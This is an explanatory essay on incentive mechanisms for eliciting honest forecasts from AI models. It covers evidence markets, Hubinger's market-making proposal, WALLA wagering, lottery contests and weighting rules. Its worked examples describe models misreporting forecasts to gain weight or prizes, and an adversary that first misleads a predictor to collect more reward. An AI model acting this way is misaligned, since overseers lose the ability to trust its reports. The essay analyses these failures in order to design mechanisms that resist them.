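When the true outcome settles the contract, Hossain and colleagues prove that a model does best to report its belief and submit all its evidence. Their market can also settle from the evidence alone. Their main example asks which of several AI models is best at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, K, the program finds the share that each candidate answers correctly. It then draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to

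exp(share correct / temperature)

A high temperature makes the draw more even, which limits how much a trader can gain by holding back questions that hurt its position. Honesty is then "near-dominant", meaning that a trader can gain at most a small amount, ε, by withholding evidence, whatever the other traders do.

The guarantee can require so much randomness in the draw that the better candidate has almost no advantage. Suppose two candidates answer 70 and 50 per cent of 100 questions correctly. At a temperature of 0.1, the better one wins the draw 88 per cent of the time. If one trader holds ten of the questions and the organiser, with an opening b of 100, wants to keep the gain from withholding below 1, the formula in *Evidence Markets* requires a temperature of about 42. The better candidate then wins 50.1 per cent of the time, so the market price would forecast something very close to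 a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can ignore the draw and compare the candidates directly on the collected questions, in which case the market is mainly a way to pay for a good test.

The proof also assumes that evidence takes no money or effort to find and that traders may withhold it but not fabricate it. The program must therefore reject false, irrelevant and duplicate submissions. Hossain and colleagues use a language model for this, whose decisions traders can challenge by staking money, and they acknowledge that it remains a central point of failure. Because the proof considers each trader's visit separately, it does not rule out the waiting strategies that are profitable when models have several turns.

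When an outside event settles the contract, the proposed measure of quality is how far new evidence shifts the judge's forecast. Under this measure, two misleading pieces of evidence would both earn a reward if the first pushed the forecast up and the second pushed it back down.

### Predicting what a person will conclude

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a way to train an AI system to answer questions, using a human's opinion as the outcome. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, then writes an argument meant to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that forecast. The predictor sees the argument and forecasts again, and the two continue until the forecasts stop changing. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

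Suppose the question is whether a drug trial was well designed. The predictor assigns a 0.7 probability that the person will answer yes. The adversary points out that many patients dropped out, and the predictor lowers its forecast to 0.4. If no further argument can move the forecast, it should match what the person would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

Despite the name, this differs from a cost-function market in almost every way. The models trade no contracts, no formula sets the price, and there is no subsidy with a fixed limit. The predictor acts as the market maker and learns what forecast to give. The adversary acts as the trader, but it is rewarded for how much it moves the forecast, whether or not the forecast gets closer to the truth. In an LMSR, a trader that moves the price away from the right probability loses money on average. Here, the only protection against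 a bad argument is that a better one may later reverse its effect.

The adversary must also be myopic at every step. An adversary that immediately makes an argument that moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.90 receives a reward of 0.40. While the predictor is still learning, an adversary that plans ahead might first mislead it into lowering the forecast to 0.20 and then correct it to 0.90, for a total reward of 1.00. Hubinger argues that developers may find it easier to check whether a model plans across steps at all than to check how far ahead it plans.

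Hubinger acknowledges that the procedure could settle on a falsehood if false arguments persuade people more than true ones. The proposed safeguard lets the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings, so it can earn a reward by exposing its own lies.

A commenter on the post also argued that market making can answer only simpler questions than debate can, because the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments instead of choosing the better of two. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and needs the sum of 1,024 numbers. Two debaters can keep halving the list to find where they disagree, which takes about ten steps, while market making would need roughly a thousand. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's answers for each half of the list. The commenter answered that such citations can be circular,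 because the predictor could use the false claims "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8" to support each other.

The same commenter doubted that the forecasts would settle. Suppose a person wants to know how many of a large number of coins landed heads. The person sees one coin at a time and assumes that half of the unseen coins landed heads, so each coin the adversary reveals moves the estimate by 0.5. If the predictor gave the true total at once, the adversary would earn nothing, so it may do better by sometimes revealing nothing to keep the predictor uncertain. Hubinger replied that an adversary that considers its effect on the predictor's training is not myopic in the required sense. Whether training can produce a suitably myopic adversary remains an open question.

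Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version. (They credit the proposal to Cameron Holmes, but Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* lists it under Hubinger's name.) The same language model played both roles, and its final judgement replaced the person's. The procedure ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first judgement to the last.

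| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The averages combine very different results. Qwen 8B gained 11 to 18 points on every test, while OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, both lost accuracy on four of the five. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA but lost more than a point on each of the ETHICS tests. Gho and colleagues found that medium-sized models tended to gain most, and suggested that larger ones had less room to improve.

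Some of the gain may come from thinking for longer, because the experiment compares each model's last answer with its first. The experiment also used only prompts and gave no model a reward for predicting well or for moving a prediction, so it does not test the incentives that Hubinger's proposal depends on.

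## Choosing between a market and other ways of paying for forecasts

A market has drawbacks even when it works well. The organiser has to fund a subsidy and arrange for the models to take turns trading, and learns little about a model that doesn't trade because it agrees with the price. Three alternatives avoid trading. In a wagering mechanism, each model submits a forecast and a stake. In a contest, the most accurate model wins a prize. In a weighting scheme, a learning algorithm gives more influence to models with better records.

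In all three, the models can submit sealed forecasts. This removes waiting and bluffing but also stops the models from learning from one another.

### Forecasts backed by a stake

The standard wagering design is the weighted-score mechanism, which Nicolas Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2008. Each model reports a probability and a wager w, and receives

w × (own score − average score of all the models, weighted by their wagers)

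In this example, the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, and the hospital group's five models each stake 10. Four report 0.8 and the fifth reports 0.9. If the regulator approves the drug, the fifth model gains 0.24 and the others lose 0.06 each. If it refuses, the fifth loses 1.36 and the others gain 0.34 each. The payments always sum to zero, so the organiser doesn't have to provide a subsidy.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, identify two problems with using this design for language models. One is that the best wager is nearly always all or nothing: a model should stake as much as it can if it predicts that it will beat the average, and nothing otherwise. The wagers therefore give little information about how much weight each forecast deserves.

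The other problem is that honest reporting may not be a model's best strategy if the other models' reports contain information. A model's own score is part of the average, so its payment equals its wager, multiplied by the others' share of the total stake and by the difference between its score and the others' average. Suppose a model stakes 10 and believes a drug has a 0.50 probability of approval. Its only rival has better evidence and will stake 30 if the drug will be approved and 10 if it won't. The rival's share is then 0.75 if the drug is approved and 0.50 if it isn't, so the model's score affects its payment more if the drug is approved. The model does best by reporting 0.60.

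Without a subsidy, models may also refuse to bet, as they may on an order book. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a subsidy would solve this problem, and asks whether a mechanism could make wagers reflect confidence.

Luo, Pennock and Wang's answer is a mechanism called WALLA, which pays each model

w × (s − b − cw)

Here s is the model's score, b is a baseline calculated only from the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a positive number that the organiser chooses. The model's forecast affects only s, so the model maximises its expected payment by maximising its expected score, whatever the other models do and whatever their forecasts reveal. Under a proper scoring rule, it does this by reporting its belief.

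To find the best wager, let A be the model's expected advantage, the expected value of s − b. The expected payment is wA − cw². Its slope is A − 2cw, which is zero at

w = A/(2c)

If A is negative, the best wager is zero. If a model assigns a probability of 0.90 and has been given the others' reports of 0.50, its expected advantage under the Brier rule is 0.16. With c = 0.5, its best wager is 0.16, for an expected payment of 0.0128. The organiser then averages the forecasts, weighted by wager. Halving c doubles every best wager and every expected payment but leaves the weights unchanged, so 1/c sets the scale of payments much as b does in an LMSR. If nobody else stakes anything, the baseline needs a fallback, such as a small stake by the organiser on its own forecast.

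### What the organiser pays and what it risks

WALLA's payments no longer sum to zero. Luo and colleagues prove that the organiser's total loss cannot exceed

(highest possible score − lowest possible score)² / (4c)

however many models take part. With the Brier rule and c = 0.5, the limit is 0.5.

WALLA is an expensive way to fund research into small corrections. In an earlier example, research costing 2 would move a model's estimate from 0.60 to 0.65, and an LMSR that made the research worthwhile had a worst-case loss of 262. Under WALLA with the Brier rule, the model's expected advantage A over rivals that report 0.60 is 0.05², or 0.0025, and its expected payment is A²/(4c). Raising that payment to 2 requires a c so small that the loss limit is 320,000. Halving a correction divides the reward by about four in an LMSR and by sixteen in WALLA.

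WALLA can also reward duplicate accounts. If a developer splits one wager equally between two accounts with the same forecast, the total penalty cw² halves. Each account's baseline then includes the other account's score, which reduces its advantage, but the developer still gains from splitting if its rivals' combined stake is more than 1.5 times its own. An LMSR doesn't reward splitting a trade in this way, so the rule of one account per developer matters more with WALLA.

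Luo and colleagues offer two versions of the baseline. WALLA I uses the average of the other models' scores, weighted by their wagers. If two rivals with equal wagers report 0.60 and 0.80, a model that reports 0.70 beats their average score by 0.01 whatever the outcome. With a small enough wager, it makes a sure profit without knowing anything about the drug. The coordination trick that Chun and Shachter describe relies on the same gap between the score of the average report and the average of the scores.

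WALLA II instead uses the score of the rivals' average forecast. Reporting 0.70 then only matches the baseline, so the sure profit disappears. But a model can gain when a rival becomes more accurate. Suppose a model believes 0.50, one rival reports 1, and another reports 0 with twice the stake. The rivals' average is 0.33. If the first rival corrects its forecast to 0.50, the average falls to 0.17, which is further from the model's belief and so easier to beat. For an organiser dealing with outside developers, this flaw seems less serious than offering a sure profit.

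### What happened when language models learned to stake

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no questions about biomedical research. In one experiment, every forecaster was a copy of Aloe, a medical model with 8 billion parameters. On each question, one randomly chosen copy received the abstract of the relevant study. The table shows AUC, the percentage chance that a method gives a higher probability of yes to a question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

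| Method | 4 copies | 8 copies | 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 |
| Centrally trained router that sees the abstracts | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| WALLA I | 81.1 | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| WALLA II | 81.1 | 79.9 | 78.7 |

A copy with the abstract scores 82.4 on its own, and a copy without it scores 60.7. In a plain average, each additional copy without the abstract dilutes the forecasts of the copies that have it. WALLA mostly avoids this because the copies learned to stake more when they had the abstract. It does nearly as well as a router that needs access to every copy's private information.

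Weighting forecasts by wagers also worked better than weighting them by confidence. In a set of artificial questions, the starting probability was 0.1 or 0.9 and the evidence often moved the right probability towards 0.50, so the informed copy was often less confident than the others. With four copies, the average divergence from the right probability was 0.26 for a plain average, 0.61 for an average weighted by confidence and 0.02 for WALLA. With twelve copies, WALLA's divergence rose to 0.13, while the divergence for weights trained centrally on all the copies' internal states stayed below 0.02.

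The training method helps explain this dilution. After each question, each copy was trained towards the wager that would have been best in hindsight, or towards zero if that wager was negative. Suppose a copy's advantage is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2. Its best wager is zero, but with c = 0.5 the hindsight wagers are 0.2 and 0, so it learns to stake 0.1. Uninformed copies therefore keep some weight. The same bias may explain why, in a test on general knowledge questions, all four participating models lost money on average, although they could have broken even by staking nothing.

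The gains were smaller with four different models and no private evidence. On questions from medical entrance exams, WALLA I was right 81.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 for the plain average, 79.8 for the best single model and 82.7 for the centrally trained weights. On the general knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than the best single model.

These experiments tested the wagers, not the honesty of the forecasts. The researchers froze the models, which had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and trained only a small network to set each model's wager from its internal state, so no model could have misreported its forecast to earn more. An organiser that rents models usually has no access to their internal states, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether such models could learn to wager from examples in their prompts. They did not compare WALLA with an LMSR.

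### Contests with a single prize

Many forecasting tournaments reward only the leaders. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this distorts forecasts. Suppose one model estimates a 0.8 probability that a regulator will approve a drug, another estimates 0.9, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the regulator refuses the drug, which has a 20 per cent chance by its own estimate. If it reports 0.95 instead, it wins if the regulator approves the drug, which raises its estimated chance of winning to 80 per cent.

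The best forecaster in a contest may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5 and three people who forecast 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. One of the two extreme forecasters wins whether or not the event happens. Asking many questions reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. The winner of a 2017 contest on American college basketball, run by the data science site Kaggle, said that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

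Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, but a model can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a report never affect who wins. Their remedy is a lottery. With n models and scores between 0 and 1, each model wins with probability

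1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

These probabilities are never negative and sum to 1. Each model's chance of winning rises in proportion to its own score, so under a proper scoring rule an honest report again gives it the best chance. In the two-model example, the model with an estimate of 0.8 has, by that estimate, a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if it reports 0.8 and a 49.4 per cent chance if it reports 0.95.

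The lottery works for any attitude to risk that a model or its owner has because, with only one prize, a better chance of winning is always preferable. An organiser could also use this idea in an LMSR by converting each model's final balance into tickets for a prize. The total number of tickets has to be fixed at the sum of the starting budgets and the worst-case loss, with the organiser holding any that the models don't earn. If the draw included only the models' tickets, the value of a ticket would depend on the outcome, and a model might do better by misreporting its forecast.

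The lottery barely favours the best model, whose chance of winning on one question can never exceed 2/n. For a series of questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold one lottery per question and give the prize to the model that wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate model becomes almost certain to win. Honesty remains strictly best if learning about one question would not change a model's beliefs about the others. The score must have upper and lower limits, which excludes the logarithmic rule.

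Suppose an organiser wants to be 90 per cent sure of choosing a model whose average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.05 of the best of five. Frongillo and colleagues derive a bound of about 41,000 questions for the lottery contest. If the models were certain to be honest, picking the one with the highest score would need at most about 3,100. An organiser that rents the models and tests them privately has little reason to worry about contest incentives, so it can use the highest score. The lottery is more useful when developers submit forecasts themselves and know that a contract or a public ranking depends on them.

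### Weighting models by their records

Weighted majority gives each model a weight based on its past losses. A developer may want more weight for its model because weight brings fees or reputation. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that this incentive can lead a model to misreport, even if the losses come from a proper scoring rule.

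Their example uses a close relative of weighted majority, which multiplies each model's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose five models start with equal weights, four report 0, and the fifth's honest forecast is 0.50. If the event happens, the four lose a lot of weight, so rescaling increases the value of the weight the fifth has kept. The fifth can therefore raise its expected weight by reporting above 0.50, which improves its score in that case. Its best report is 0.58 with η = 0.5 and about 0.52 with η = 0.1, so slower learning leaves less to gain from misreporting.

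Freeman and colleagues remove the problem with a rule called weighted-score update (WSU):

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

This is the weighted-score mechanism again, with each model automatically staking a fraction η of its weight. The new weights already sum to 1, so they need no rescaling. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains why rules of this kind encourage honest forecasts. If a model's next weight falls linearly as its loss rises, the model can raise its expected weight only by lowering its expected loss.

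WSU's total loss exceeds the best model's by at most 2√(T ln K) after T questions with K models. For five models and 1,000 questions, that is about 80. Weighted majority has the same bound, so in this general case requiring honesty does not worsen the bound. But with the Brier penalty, a suitable version of weighted majority has a regret that does not grow with T, and Freeman and colleagues did not prove the same for WSU. They also ran the algorithms on people's forecasts of 267 American football games. WSU did almost as well as the rule it replaces, and weighted majority did better than both. The forecasts were already fixed, so the comparison left out any benefit from honesty.

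WSU's guarantee covers only a model that maximizes its expected weight on the next question. One that maximizes its weight much further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples were negligible. Later work has dealt with such models in two ways.

Frongillo and colleagues allow small misreports. They prove that with suitable versions of FTRL, any report too far from the model's belief does worse than some other report, whatever the other models do. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) gives the permitted distance as proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, that is about 0.03 if the constant is 1. The regret bound is still proportional to √T, even when regret is measured against the best model's true beliefs.

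*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) achieves exact honesty with repeated lotteries. Before each new question, the program picks a model at random for every settled question and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. The model with the fewest points supplies the next forecast. A lower expected loss on any question improves a model's chances of being chosen in every later round, so the model has no reason to sacrifice accuracy now for influence later. As in the lottery contest, this assumes that information about one question doesn't affect beliefs about another. The regret grows roughly with √(TK) instead of √(T ln K), so exact honesty adds little regret with five models but a lot with hundreds.

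With only about five models, it is better to ask all of them each question, even though asking just one might save money. Freeman and colleagues have an algorithm that asks one model per question and gives models an incentive to report honestly. However, its regret bound for five models is just over 1,000 after 1,000 questions, so the bound guarantees nothing at that point. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proves that the algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to T^(2/3), the same rate as in the bound, where T is the number of questions.

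### Which method suits which situation

The table compares the methods for models that act alone.

| Method | When honesty is best | Most the organiser can lose | What it learns about each model | Questions and rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSR | For a myopic, risk-neutral model that meets the other conditions listed earlier | b ln N, from equal opening prices | The price it leaves, if it trades | One question, with trades in turn |
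| WALLA | For any risk-neutral model with a stake | (score range)²/(4c) | Its forecast and its own estimate of its advantage | One sealed round, after many questions spent learning to wager |
| Lottery contest | For any attitude to risk, if the questions are unrelated | The prize | Its forecasts and its rank | One sealed round per question, and many questions to find the best model |
| WSU | For a model that cares about its next weight | Nothing beyond any fixed fees | Its forecasts and its record | Many questions that settle one after another |

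The choice depends mainly on whether the models hold different evidence and whether the organiser has many similar questions to ask.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One question, different evidence | LMSR with one turn per model |
| One question, the same evidence | Plain average, with a fixed fee per model |
| Many questions, with the best evidence moving from model to model | WALLA if the organiser or developers can train the wagers, otherwise an LMSR |
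| Many questions, the same evidence, some models consistently better | WSU |
| Choosing one model for future work | Lottery contest if developers submit the forecasts, otherwise the highest score in a private test |

WSU doesn't suit a single question because every model starts with the same weight. Like Kelly betting with carried-over budgets, it also adapts slowly when which model has the best evidence keeps changing.

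The choice also depends on whether the models have memory. WSU works with models without memory because the organiser's program stores the weights. If a developer tracks its model's weight and trains the model to increase that weight over many questions, the organiser should use a low learning rate or Komiyama and colleagues' lotteries. WALLA requires each model to have information about when it tends to beat the others, which a model without memory can get only from training or from a record of past results in its prompt. An LMSR can use fresh copies of a model if the organiser takes the precautions described earlier.

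The hospital group has one question and models with different evidence, so an LMSR is the natural choice. The group should still collect a sealed forecast from each model before trading opens, as in the test with planted evidence. If it later asks about other drugs, these forecasts will provide the records it needs to use WSU.
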